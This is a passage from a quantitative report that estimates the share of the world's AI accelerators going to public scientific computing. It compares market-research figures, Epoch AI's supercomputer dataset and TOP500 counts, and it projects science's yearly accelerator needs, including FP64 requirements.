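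The raw ratio is lower in more recent data. ServerNews' *Рынок серверов для HPC и научных ИИ-задач вырос почти на 20 %* reports that Hyperion's figure for server revenue was $16.5 billion in the first half of 2026, up 19.9 percent from a year earlier, while the number of systems sold rose only 4.4 percent. IDC's server total for the same six months was $288.9 billion, with $122.6 billion in the first quarter (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) and $166.3 billion in the second. Hyperion's figure is 5.7 percent of IDC's. If the 2025 conversion still holds, science's share of accelerator spending was about 2.3 percent (author's arithmetic, 5.7 × 0.40).

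### Checking the estimate against chips

The money-based estimate for 2025 is well above the 0.6 percent of chips estimated from the count of TOP500 machines, even after the allowance for missing machines. At $30,000 each, a price between those of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, $5.6 billion would buy about 188,000 accelerators. The count for machines installed in 2025 was 39,396 accelerators, or about 53,000 with the allowance.

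Delivery dates explain little of this, since the known 2026 machines contain only 18,400 accelerators. Small university clusters could explain more, because Hyperion's surveys can pick up a department that buys two servers, whereas the machine count relies on a guess for everything below the TOP500. Some of Hyperion's public buyers, such as an intelligence agency or a government programme to train language models, may also fall outside the middle definition.

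An estimate of the number of GPUs already in use suggests that the money-based figure is too high. Head Topics' *HPC Market Sees 19.9% Spending Rise as Dell Surpasses HPE*, a summary of an article in The Register, puts the installed base in "HPC and AI for science" at about 1.2 million GPUs by the end of 2026, compared with 18 to 20 million general-purpose GPUs and 13 to 17 million custom AI chips worldwide. The HPC figure, which includes GPUs owned by industry, is therefore 3.2 to 3.9 percent of all accelerators. If public buyers own 40 percent of the 1.2 million, they have 480,000 GPUs, or 1.3 to 1.5 percent of the world's accelerators (author's arithmetic). The 480,000 is within the machine count's range of 309,000 to 517,000.

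Hyperion's revenue figures are hard to reconcile with an installed base of only 1.2 million GPUs. Its server sales for 2024 and 2025, plus its forecast of $32 billion for 2026, total $86.6 billion. Using the fractions above, about $41.6 billion of that would be spent on accelerators, enough for 1.4 million at $30,000 each. Purchases in those three years alone would exceed the estimated installed base, which also includes older chips. Either accelerators account for less of the spending than assumed, or the estimate of 1.2 million is too low. The first explanation is more likely because the estimate agrees with the machine count, but this evidence is inconclusive because the estimate comes from a second-hand summary.

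A forecast from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, puts an approximate ceiling on science's share. According to 聯合新聞網's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (2026), DIGITIMES expects 68 percent of high-end AI servers in 2026 to go to North American cloud companies, 17 percent to AI-focused clouds, nearly 6 percent to leading AI laboratories and 4 percent to Chinese cloud companies. That leaves about 5 percent (author's arithmetic) for everyone else, including banks, manufacturers, government AI programmes and science. A science share above 5 percent is hard to reconcile with these figures, and even 2.6 percent would be about half of the remainder. The ceiling is approximate because DIGITIMES counts servers, which hold different numbers of accelerators, and may not class every scientific machine as an AI server.

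### How reliable the firms are

Hyperion bases its market figures on surveys of buyers and suppliers, according to insideHPC's *Hyperion* (2025). Suppliers know what they sold, so their answers can be better evidence than anything in public accounts. But Hyperion doesn't publish the individual answers, and outsiders can't check how it fills gaps or decides which of a supplier's sales count as HPC.

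Changes in scope can look like growth. Hyperion's estimate for 2023 consisted of $15 billion from traditional suppliers and $5.5 billion from suppliers it added in 2024, which account for the 36.7 percent enlargement. With the added suppliers included in both years, the market grew by 43 percent from 2023 to 2025 (author's arithmetic, 29.4 ÷ 20.6). Comparing the old $15 billion with the $29.4 billion for 2025 would suggest that it had nearly doubled.

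Hyperion and Intersect360 also disagree about whether the market grew in 2025. Hyperion's May 2026 update puts growth in on-premises server revenue at 15.0 percent, although the dollar figures in ServerNews imply 16.7 percent. In October 2025, Intersect360's Snell forecast that the whole HPC-AI market would shrink by 4.5 percent that year, with servers flat, because of cuts to US academic grants and some national agencies. Part of the disagreement comes from scope, since Hyperion's total includes AI-centric servers from the suppliers it added, and Snell made his forecast before the year ended. Still, if public budgets shrank while companies bought more AI servers, public buyers' share of Hyperion's total fell in 2025, and 40 percent may be too high an estimate of that share.

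Figures for part of a year need similar care. In October 2025, Joseph and colleagues reported that the market had grown by 25 percent in the first half. If that applied to servers, growth in the second half was only about 10 percent. This is the author's calculation from ServerNews' figures of $25.2 billion for 2024, $29.4 billion for 2025 and $13.8 billion for the first half of 2025.

The firms also depend on the industry they measure. Intersect360 sells subscriptions, custom surveys and white papers. A company called CPC sponsored the breakfast briefing where Hyperion presented its enlarged market in November 2024, and IBM, which distributes Hyperion's cloud forecast, sells computing itself. Suppliers benefit when analysts describe a large and growing market, so the firms have an incentive to define HPC broadly. This does not prove that clients influenced the numbers, and Intersect360's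 forecast of a decline in 2025 went against suppliers' interests.

News reports introduce further errors. Techzine's headline presents $27.5 billion as total investment in AI data centres in 2026, but the article gives that figure for "enterprise AI systems" alone and puts AI data-centre spending in 2025 at more than $300 billion. ServerNews reports Dell's HPC sales in the first half of 2026 as $4.2 billion and Head Topics reports them as $3.93 billion, although both cite Hyperion. Head Topics' figures for Dell, HPE and other suppliers do add up to the market total.

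IDC has the broadest coverage, but its categories can misclassify scientific hardware. It counts a server as non-accelerated if the user buys the accelerators separately and installs them, as a university group with a small budget might. It also excludes graphics processors "fused to the motherboard" from accelerated servers, though its definition of a GPU allows for integrated ones. This leaves unclear how IDC would classify a machine with AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU. Such cases barely affect the total for a $444 billion market, but they could greatly distort a direct measure of scientific purchases based on IDC's categories.

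## How the science share has fallen, and why published figures disagree

People who look up science's share of AI computing will probably first find a figure far above the estimates so far. That figure is based on a list of large machines that researchers were able to find, which omits most of the world's accelerators. From this list, Epoch AI reports that the private sector's share of "global AI computing capacity" grew from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, which seems to leave 20 percent for governments and universities.

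### The dataset behind the 80 percent

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists a machine only if it contained chips suited to AI training, stood on a single campus and, on the day it started up, had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputer.

The team ran Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted machine names and chip counts from the results, and the team checked the candidates by hand. They added machines from company announcements, Epoch's database of AI models and the TOP500, where they too calculated accelerator counts from core counts. This produced 825 entries, of which they used 470 to calculate the sector shares after removing likely duplicates, doubtful reports, machines below the threshold and machines not yet running.

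The study sorts supercomputers into three groups by owner. Private machines belong to companies, and public machines belong to government bodies or universities. Mixed machines either have owners of both kinds or are private projects that got more than 25 percent of their funding from a government. The public share of computing power, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in March 2025. The private share was then about 80 percent, and mixed machines made up the other 5 percent or so. Counting everything that isn't private as public therefore gives 20 percent, which overstates the public share by a third.

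Both sectors grew. According to Epoch AI, total private capacity increased 2.7-fold a year and total public capacity 1.8-fold.

### Why 15 percent is not the science share

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is very uneven. They found about 43 percent of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. The list has 64,000 of Intel's Max chips, which is essentially all of Aurora, but only 95,000 Google TPUs out of more than 4 million. Aurora, a single machine at a national laboratory, therefore accounts for about two-thirds as many chips on the list as Google's TPUs do (author's arithmetic, 64,000 ÷ 95,000).

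Laboratories announce their machines because they want scientists to apply for time on them. A hyperscaler has little reason to tell competitors how many chips it has, and may publicise only its largest sites. The researchers acknowledge that they probably cover government machines much better than commercial ones, yet they call the overall distribution "broadly representative". That is reasonable for the trend, which is too large to be an artefact, but not for the level of the public share. Correcting the level takes one formula:

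public share of world capacity = public share of the list × (coverage of all machines ÷ coverage of public machines)

The 15 percent figure would be right only if the list missed public machines as often as commercial ones. Allowing three months for installation, about 6.7 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2024 would have been running by the end of March 2025. Fifteen percent of that is 1.0 million H100e, or more than 20 machines the size of El Capitan (author's arithmetic). The TOP500 count is far below that, and governments probably could not have hidden so many machines.

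Some other differences would remain even with perfect coverage:

- **Size.** By March 2025 a new machine needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify, which excludes most university clusters. It also excludes commercial servers at smaller sites, many of which answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a lower threshold of 1,000 H100s for machines built after 2024, but that is still larger than most university clusters.
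- **Use.** A state-owned centre that trains a national language model counts as public, although it falls outside the middle definition. A university's rented chips count as private.
- **Chip type.** The list includes China's Sunway OceanLight, with 108,000 processors that serve mainly as CPUs. The researchers were unsure whether to count them as AI chips.
- **Period.** The 15 percent is a stock share, whereas a production cap would apply to new chips.

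The figure is also getting old, and Epoch AI has marked the dataset as deprecated. Epoch AI has also renamed it "GPU clusters" because many of the machines do work unrelated to AI.

### Rescaling the figure

If the list contains every public machine and 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, public machines had 1.5 to 3 percent of world capacity in March 2025 (author's arithmetic, multiplying their 15 percent share of listed capacity by 0.10 and 0.20). If the list contains only half of public capacity, the range doubles to 3 to 6 percent.

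We can check this against the TOP500 count by converting the list from Pilz and colleagues to H100e. They put American machines at 850,000 H100e, about 75 percent of the total, so the whole list had about 1.13 million H100e, including about 170,000 in public machines. The TOP500 count gives 143,000 H100e for the end of 2024 (194,000 minus about 51,000 in machines installed later), or 192,000 with the allowance for missing machines. The list's public machines therefore had 2.5 percent of the 6.7 million H100e running worldwide, compared with 2.1 percent for the TOP500 count, or 2.9 percent with the allowance (all author's arithmetic).

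The match is partly luck. Aurora's 64,000 chips account for only 0.3 percent of the list's total computing power. At 0.61 H100e each, the ratio used in the machine count, they would account for about 3.4 percent, and the public total would rise to roughly 206,000 H100e, or 3.1 percent of the world's (author's arithmetic). But the list's public group also includes state AI centres, which raises its share. Both methods draw on the TOP500, so their agreement is little evidence about machines that never appear there. Still, both fit a public share of 2 to 3 percent in early 2025 rather than 15 percent.

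By the end of 2025, scientific supercomputers' share of the stock in the count had fallen to 1.6 percent, measured in H100e. The share also depends on which world total is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates those data to January 8, 2026. Dividing the same 249,000 scientific H100e by 15 million gives 1.7 percent, and dividing by Epoch's later figure of 20 million sold by the end of 2025 gives 1.2 percent (author's arithmetic).

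### From Summit to JUPITER

The table compares each of four large public machines with one year's world output of AI accelerators. This shows the fall in the science share without relying on how fully any source covers commercial data centres. The shares were calculated for this report. Frontier's chips are added to the 2022 world total because that total covers only Nvidia.

| Machine | Accelerators | World output used | Share of that output |
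|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, running by January 2019 | 27,648 | 1.0 million (2022, as a ceiling) | More than 2.8% |
| Frontier, 2022 | 38,416 | 1.0 million (2022) | 3.7% |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 45,000 | 7.9 million (2024) | 0.57% |
| JUPITER, 2025 | 23,536 | 9.5 million (2025) | 0.25% |

Summit, at Oak Ridge, had more accelerators than any other leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019. Its share is the least certain because Epoch's sales estimates begin in 2022. Sales had been growing quickly, so output in Summit's time was almost certainly below the 2022 level, and its true share above the 2.8 percent calculated from 2022 sales. If output was a quarter of the 2022 level, a figure chosen only for illustration, Summit alone took about 11 percent of a year's supply (author's arithmetic, 27,648 ÷ 250,000).

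The 2022 total is a rough estimate. Epoch AI records $11.3 billion of Nvidia data-centre computing revenue for the year to January 2023 and prices the A100, the main chip at the time, at $10,000 to $15,000. That implies 0.75 to 1.13 million chips and a share for Frontier of 3.3 to 4.9 percent (author's arithmetic). Including Google's TPUs, which Epoch tracks only from 2023, would lower Frontier's share.

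JUPITER is a smaller machine than El Capitan, so the last step in the table exaggerates the fall. If size is held constant, a machine with 45,000 accelerators would have taken about 4.3 percent of output in 2022, 0.57 percent in 2024 and 0.47 percent in 2025, and would take 0.38 percent of the 12 million projected for 2026 (author's arithmetic). Most of the drop came between 2022 and 2024, during the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT's release. Some of that drop appears only because the 2022 total omits several chipmakers that the 2024 total includes.

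### A smaller share of a much larger total

Laboratories kept adding computing capacity while their share fell. At 1.8-fold growth a year, public capacity would have increased 34-fold in the six years from 2019 (author's arithmetic, 1.8⁶). But private capacity was growing 2.7-fold a year, so the ratio of public to private capacity shrank by a third every year. From a starting public share of 60 percent, those rates would reduce it to about 12 percent after six years, close to the 15 percent in the data.

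Spending rose too. In 2025 dollars, Pilz and colleagues put Summit's hardware at about $200 million and Frontier's and El Capitan's at about $600 million each. They estimate that Colossus, the xAI machine that led their list in March 2025, cost $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest public machine they knew of, had 22 percent of Colossus's computing power.

Better chips account for most of the growth in the computing power of leading public machines. The number of chips per machine grew by only about 11 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval −11 to 38 percent), compared with 83 percent a year for leading private machines. A laboratory that replaces an old flagship therefore gets far more computing power from a similar number of accelerators, while a company gets many more accelerators as well as better ones.

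Scientific computing has certainly grown since 2019, but it is less clear whether laboratories are now buying more accelerators each year. The number installed in the TOP500 count fell from 96,144 in 2023 to 39,396 in 2025, though this could be a lull between large purchases rather than a decline.

### Why the published figures range so widely

Many of the largest figures come from subtracting large buyers' share from the total. In January 2025, Snell wrote that the hyperscale market consumed over three-quarters of HPC-AI infrastructure, which leaves less than a quarter for everyone else. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has said its largest cloud customers bring in roughly half of its data-centre revenue, which leaves roughly half from all other customers. In both cases the remainder includes many buyers besides laboratories, so it sets only a very loose upper limit on the science share.

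The table lists the main estimates, from the broadest group of users to the narrowest. "Count" means the tally of TOP500 machines, including the allowance for missing ones. Ranges are in brackets. The author calculated every share except those from Snell, Epoch AI, and Pilz and colleagues, for which the author did only the subtraction.

| Estimate | Users included | Unit | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
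| Remainder of Nvidia's revenue (Epoch AI) | All but the largest cloud customers | Dollars | 2025, flow | About 50% |
| Remainder of world capacity | All but the five largest hyperscalers | H100e | End of 2025, stock | 29% |
| Remainder of HPC-AI market (Snell) | All but hyperscalers | Infrastructure, unit not stated | Early 2025 | Under 25% |
| Non-private machines (Epoch AI) | Public and mixed owners | Computing power of listed machines | 2025, stock | 20% |
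| Public machines (Pilz and colleagues) | Public owners | 16-bit computing power of listed machines | 2019, stock | 60% |
| Same | Same | Same | March 2025, stock | 15% |
| Same, rescaled by coverage | Same | World computing power | March 2025, stock | 1.5–3.0% |
| Hyperion's servers ÷ IDC's | All HPC, including industry | Dollars, whole servers | 2025, flow | 6.6% |
| Remainder of DIGITIMES forecast | All but clouds and leading AI laboratories | High-end AI servers | 2026, flow | About 5% |
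| Installed GPUs (Head Topics) | All HPC, including industry | Chips | End of 2026, stock | 3.2–3.9% |
| Same, public part | Public buyers | Chips | End of 2026, stock | 1.3–1.5% |
| Revenue estimate | Middle definition | Dollars, accelerators only | 2025, flow | 2.6% (1.6–3.8) |
| Count | Middle definition | Chips | End of 2025, stock | 2.0% (1.6–2.7) |
| Count | Middle definition | H100e | End of 2025, stock | 1.6% (1.2–2.8) |
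| Count | Wide definition | Chips | 2023–2025, flow | 1.6% |
| Count | Middle definition | Chips | 2023–2025, flow | 1.5% (0.9–2.5) |
| Count | Middle definition | H100e | 2023–2025, flow | 1.2% (0.8–1.9) |
| Count | Middle definition | Chips | 2025, flow | 0.6% (0.4–0.9) |
| Count | Middle definition | H100e | 2025, flow | 0.4% (0.3–0.7) |
| Count | Narrow definition | Chips | 2023–2025, flow | 1.1% |

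Most of the disagreement disappears when the figures use the same unit and cover the same users and period. The remaining gap is between the two estimates for 2025, 2.6 percent of spending and 0.6 percent of chips. The different units explain part of it, because the estimated $5.6 billion of public spending would buy only 2.0 percent of that year's chips at $30,000 each (author's arithmetic, 188,000 ÷ 9.5 million).

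Discounts would again widen the gap between the revenue estimate and the machine count. Pilz and colleagues cite trade reporting implying that Oak Ridge got nearly 50 percent off the GPUs in Summit, and that industry partners have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as national laboratories. At half price, $5.6 billion would buy about 4 percent of the world's 2025 chips, seven times the share in the machine count. Laboratories probably have less bargaining power now that AI companies will buy every chip available, but any discount makes the two figures harder to reconcile. This suggests that the revenue estimate attributes too much of the market to public science, so I would give the count more weight.

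### The flow share to use from here

The estimates below are based on the middle definition and given in chips, as a share of the 9.5 million accelerators sold in 2025. They are judgements based on the evidence above and have no formal confidence level.

| | Share of chips | Accelerators a year | Approximate share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 48,000 | 0.3% |
| Central | 1.0% | 95,000 | 0.6% |
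| High | 2.5% | 238,000 | 1.4% |

The central estimate uses a three-year average of installations to smooth out large, irregular purchases. Scientific users installed about 96,000 accelerators a year from 2023 to 2025 (215,548 counted, multiplied by 1.34 for missing machines and divided by three), which is 1.0 percent of 2025 output. The three-year average share is higher, at 1.5 percent, because output was much smaller in 2023 and 2024. A set-aside would start from present output, so 2025 output is the better denominator.

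The low estimate is close to the count for 2025 alone, and would be right if that year was typical of the years ahead rather than a lull. The high estimate is the top of the range for 2023 to 2025, and is high enough to include the 2.0 percent that the revenue estimate implies. A higher share would require many scientific machines that appear in neither the TOP500 nor the searches by Pilz and colleagues.

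The last column assumes that scientific users keep buying the same mix of chips as in 2023 to 2025. Those chips averaged 0.79 H100e each, compared with 1.4 for all accelerators sold in 2025 (author's arithmetic, 171,300 ÷ 215,548 and 13.3 ÷ 9.5). If scientific users still buy 96,000 accelerators a year, their purchases will be 0.8 percent of the 12 million projected for 2026.

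## How many accelerators science would need each year

Scientific users installed about 96,000 accelerators a year from 2023 to 2025. Laboratories could install only what they could pay for and suppliers would deliver, so research may have needed more. A reserve based on past purchases alone would make any shortage permanent. A better estimate starts with the machines already running and adjusts for new orders and signs of unmet demand. Figures without a named source are calculations from the inputs shown.

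### Replacing what is already installed

Laboratories have to buy some accelerators every year just to keep the number they have, because old machines fail or become too costly to run. The basic rule is:

yearly demand = installed accelerators ÷ service life in years + yearly growth in the number installed

The machine count's central estimate was 384,000 scientific accelerators in November 2026, under the middle definition. Keeping that number constant would take 55,000 replacements a year if accelerators last seven years and 77,000 if they last five.

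Large centres replace their machines closer to every five years. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, writes that every centre has received a new machine "every five years or so". He also reports that Helios will succeed Aurora in 2028. TOP500 lists Aurora as installed in 2023. Frontier will be about six years old when its successor, Discovery, arrives. A university with a small budget may keep its chips longer.

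Growth is harder to estimate. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading public machines rose by about 11 percent a year, though their confidence interval includes a decline. If the whole stock grows at that rate, growth adds 42,000 accelerators a year under the rule. Including replacements, the total is 97,000 a year if accelerators last seven years, or 119,000 if they last five.

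Those totals are somewhat too high. When a stock is growing, the machines that reach the end of their lives date from years when laboratories bought fewer chips. With N accelerators installed, growth of g a year and a service life of L years, the corrected formula is:

yearly demand = g × N ÷ (1 − (1 + g)^−L)

The result is 81,000 for seven years and 104,000 for five. The table shows the results of both methods for the low, central and high counts, in thousands of accelerators a year.

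| Installed, November 2026 | 7 years, no growth | 5 years, no growth | 7 years, 11% growth | 5 years, 11% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 309 (low) | 44 | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| 384 (central) | 55 | 77 | 81 | 104 |
| 517 (high) | 74 | 103 | 110 | 140 |

Laboratories actually bought 96,000 accelerators a year, which is between the two central results that allow for growth. That was roughly enough to replace old machines and expand slowly.

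The formula assumes that each old chip is replaced by one new chip, although newer chips do more work. El Capitan's MI300As average 40 teraflops each on Linpack, and the MI355Xs in Cambridge's Zenith average 60. Matching El Capitan's score would take about 30,000 MI355Xs instead of 45,000 MI300As. A laboratory that only wanted to maintain its computing power could buy a third fewer chips. But the leading public machines did not use fewer chips as chips improved, so laboratories have evidently preferred to run larger problems.

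### Machines on order

Orders give some idea of what laboratories expect to need, but few of them come with a chip count.

| Machine | Accelerators | Planned date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 MI355X | Early 2026 | Opened in November |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell | First half of 2026 | Still in planning in June |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell | None given | Still in planning in June |
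| Doudna, Berkeley | Vera Rubin, number unknown | Late 2026 | Pilot system delivered in January |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Vera Rubin, number unknown | 2027 | On order |
| Vision, Los Alamos | Vera Rubin, number unknown | 2028 | On order |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | MI430X, number unknown | 2028 | In development |
| Helios, Argonne | Unknown | 2028 | In planning in late 2025 |
| HLRE-5, German Climate Computing Center | GB200, number unknown | Early 2028 | On order |

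The list leaves out other large projects, including Alice Recoque and Blue Lion in Europe and FugakuNEXT in Japan, so it understates what public laboratories have planned.

The delays are already considerable. ORNL originally promised Lux for early 2026. Equinox was due in the first half of the year, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. But in June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages", and in July, *Genesis Mission*, from the laboratory's computing facility (ALCF), put them in "early stages of development".

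Doudna's pilot system has 144 Blackwell GPUs, and Berkeley Lab planned to install the full machine in late 2026 for more than 11,000 users. NNSA (2026) announced Mission and Vision, the two Los Alamos machines, in July. ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI* gives their deployment dates.

OLCF's *Discovery, the game-changing successor to Frontier, is coming!* says that each Discovery node will have four MI430Xs but lists the system's size as "Not reported at this time". heise online's *Supercomputers* puts the system's cost at around $500 million, which would buy 32,000 to 37,500 accelerators at Frontier's or El Capitan's cost per accelerator. If accelerators instead take 60 percent of the budget and cost $30,000 each, it would buy only 10,000. Discovery could therefore be much faster than Frontier with far fewer chips.

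### What one very large order would do

Solstice accounts for almost nine-tenths of the accelerators in the table's published counts. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle to Build Largest* lists 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox. Each GPU counted is probably a whole package rather than an individual die. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer For* reports up to 2,200 exaflops of AI performance for the two machines together, or 20 petaflops per GPU, which matches Nvidia's 4-bit rating for a package.

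Solstice's chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, would provide 250,000 H100e, nearly as much as the 273,000 in all the scientific supercomputers counted. How much they affect the science share depends on how much of the machine scientists get. The table adds Solstice to the usual 96,000 accelerators in a year when the world makes 12 million, the projection for 2026.

| Part of Solstice used for science | Scientific accelerators that year | Share of chips |
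|---|---|---|
| None | 96,000 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 106,000 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 146,000 | 1.2% |
| All | 196,000 | 1.6% |

One supercomputer order could double science's share for a year or barely change it. Spread over a five-year service life, the machine's 100,000 accelerators average 20,000 a year.

Lux is the best available precedent for how commercial partners divide a machine. Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reserves the other half for paid use. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing and offer the rest to public or private partners. A university could buy time, and that time would count as science. But the minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or about 40 nodes (320 GPUs) running continuously. Few research groups are likely to need or afford that much.

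Solstice's terms are much less clear. Lockwood could not tell who was paying for it, where it would be built or what research it would serve. He speculates that cloud companies may build commercial AI services next to the laboratories and give the Department of Energy some of the capacity in return. The department's announcement did mention "shared computing power between government and industry".

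*Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build another centre with 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has agreed to supply GPUs. The first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money in 18 months. By the revenue estimate, that is slightly more than public scientific users worldwide spent on accelerators in 2025. Argonne also wants to hear from organisations that would use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve capacity (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*, 2026). The centre may be a new version of Solstice, which has the same site and number of GPUs, so counting both could count the same chips twice.

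Investors who put up $6 billion will probably want much of the computing time or the income from selling it. CASC, a coalition of 112 American research computing organisations, responded by asking Argonne to keep an affordable tier for academic researchers and students, including those at smaller institutions (CASC, 2026). Until Argonne publishes an allocation rule, it would be unwise to count either plan as providing 100,000 accelerators for science.

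### Do purchases understate need?

There is good evidence that laboratories have trouble getting chips. Lockwood argues that scientific buyers are "second in line" and cannot get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume until hyperscalers' orders are filled. The Blackwell systems he found on the November 2025 TOP500 list all used eight-GPU servers, not the 72-GPU racks that hyperscalers were installing. Snell also reports that suppliers prioritize deliveries to hyperscalers.

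Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's compilers, suggested another explanation, that the HPC community was uneasy about Blackwell. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which supplies storage for Doudna's pilot system, and previously worked at Microsoft, so he knows both markets but has commercial ties to them. Lockwood's explanation fits the orders since then better, because Argonne, Stuttgart's computing centre and the German Climate Computing Center have all chosen Blackwell chips despite any unease.

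In May 2026 Joseph and colleagues reported that shortages of GPUs, memory and solid-state drives were still affecting installations, and that exascale machines were taking longer to pass the acceptance tests buyers run before taking over a system. Such delays move purchases from one year to another but don't necessarily reduce them. The lower end of the market for on-premises systems "continues to struggle", which is more worrying for universities.

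Money is the other limit. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that the programme is "limited by funding" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommends about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil has an obvious interest in asking for more, but if he is right, a guaranteed right to buy chips would not help much by itself, because laboratories would still lack the money.

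Gil says that the programme received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, or about one for every 17 proposals (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*, 2026). The proposals were for project funding as well as computing, and reviewers probably rejected many on merit, so the ratio doesn't mean that science needs 17 times as many accelerators.

The number of hours requested from programmes that give away computing time overstates need, perhaps by a lot. Applicants have little reason to limit their requests when the time is free, and some ask for extra because they expect reviewers to cut every request. The same group can also apply to several programmes for one project. Better evidence would be the work that reviewers approved but could not schedule, adjusted for the hours that successful applicants left unused.

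Willingness to pay is not a fair test of need either. CASC's request for an affordable tier implies that many academics would drop out if they had to pay commercial rates. They could drop out because their work has little value or because their grants are small, and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

Some scientific problems could use far more chips. Climate scientists usually repeat a simulation with slightly different starting conditions to separate a trend from natural variation. Each 30-year run of the JUPITER climate model takes 75 days on 20,480 GH200s, so ten runs a year would occupy about 42,000 GH200s full time, nearly twice as many as JUPITER has.

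Better methods can reduce the need for accelerators just as much. Lockwood describes the winner of the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for achievements in HPC, a tsunami warning system for the Cascadia subduction zone off the west coast of North America. Solving the original problem directly would have taken ten years on a machine running at one exaflop. The researchers reformulated it so that the largest stage was 621 independent calculations, each taking about an hour on 512 A100s. That is about 318,000 GPU-hours, or the work of 36 A100s over a year. The calculations could also run at several centres, so the team did not need one enormous machine.

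Shortages have probably kept laboratories from buying as many accelerators as they would at present prices with adequate budgets. The size of the gap is uncertain, and the number of applications is a poor measure of it.

### Why the type of chip matters

A reserve with enough accelerators could still fail if they were the wrong kind. In Snell's survey, FP64's share is 57 percent overall and 65 percent in astrophysics, physics and weather. Another 20 percent is 32-bit arithmetic, and the very low precisions that AI chips are increasingly designed for are rare. These percentages are averages of survey answers, so they may not match how chip-hours are divided.

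The table compares FP64 speeds. Each speed except the B300's is the Linpack score of a machine from the TOP500 count, divided by its number of accelerators. The table uses the H200 in place of the H100, which has the same Hopper GPU.

| Accelerator | FP64 speed (teraflops) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 42 | Linpack, Helma |
| Nvidia B200 | 34 | Linpack, NHN Cloud |
| Nvidia B300 | Little more than 1 | Nvidia's peak rating |
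| AMD MI300A | 40 | Linpack, El Capitan |
| AMD MI355X | 60 | Linpack, Zenith |

Peak ratings are higher than Linpack scores. OLCF rates the MI355X at 78 teraflops, and TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer, powering everything from nuclear fusion* (2026) calculates that Lux reached about 70 percent of its peak and El Capitan about 64 percent. So the B300's real speed is probably below its rating, and it would take more than 30 B300s to match one H200. Yet a B300 counts as 2.53 H100e.

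Linpack exaggerates the importance of FP64 speed for many simulations, though. An MI355X can perform 78 trillion FP64 operations a second but read only 8 trillion bytes from memory. Since an FP64 number takes 8 bytes, a program has to perform about 78 operations on each number it reads to keep the chip fully occupied. Many simulations perform far fewer and spend much of their time waiting for data. Lockwood considers the B200 better than Hopper for most real HPC work because its memory is faster and its FP64 speed is similar.

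That argument does not hold for the B300. Its memory is about as fast as the MI355X's, but the chip can perform only about one FP64 operation on each number it reads, so arithmetic speed would limit even simulations that are usually limited by memory speed. Emulating FP64 in software with lower-precision arithmetic could fix this for some programs.

Chipmakers still serve scientific users. Nvidia is promoting the "native double-precision" performance of its next platform (Davison, 2026, *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science*). AMD's MI430X will go into Discovery, but OLCF has not yet reported the performance of Discovery's nodes, so the MI355X is the newest AMD chip with a measured score in the table.

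Some scientific work may not need accelerators. The German Climate Computing Center will use Nvidia's Vera CPUs alongside GB200s in HLRE-5, according to TecAdmin's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Platform* (2026). Nvidia claims that in its own test, Vera ran an airflow simulation 1.9 times as fast as competing CPUs. If such CPUs prove good enough for weather and climate models, a cap on accelerators would affect those fields less.

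### Low, central and high demand

The final estimates add an allowance for unmet demand to the replacement formula. They use the middle definition and are averages over several years.

| | Installed | Service life | Growth | Allowance for unmet demand | Accelerators needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 384,000 | 7 years | None | None | 55,000 |
| Central | 384,000 | 5 years | 11% | 25% | 130,000 |
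| High | 517,000 | 5 years | 11% | 50% | 210,000 |

Buying the low estimate each year would keep the number of chips in use at its present level, and scientists would still gain computing power as newer chips replaced old ones. This estimate is well below recent purchases, so it suits a government that wants to protect existing research but not expand it.

The central estimate is 35 percent above recent purchases. Without the 25 percent allowance for unmet demand, it would be 104,000, only 8 percent above them. The size of the allowance is a judgement, because the evidence of shortages and tight budgets shows that purchases understate need but not by how much. The high estimate assumes that the TOP500 count missed many machines and that unmet demand is twice as large.

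If the double-precision (FP64) share in Snell's survey applies to chips, about 74,000 of the 130,000 accelerators in the central estimate would need good FP64 performance. The rest could be ordinary AI accelerators.

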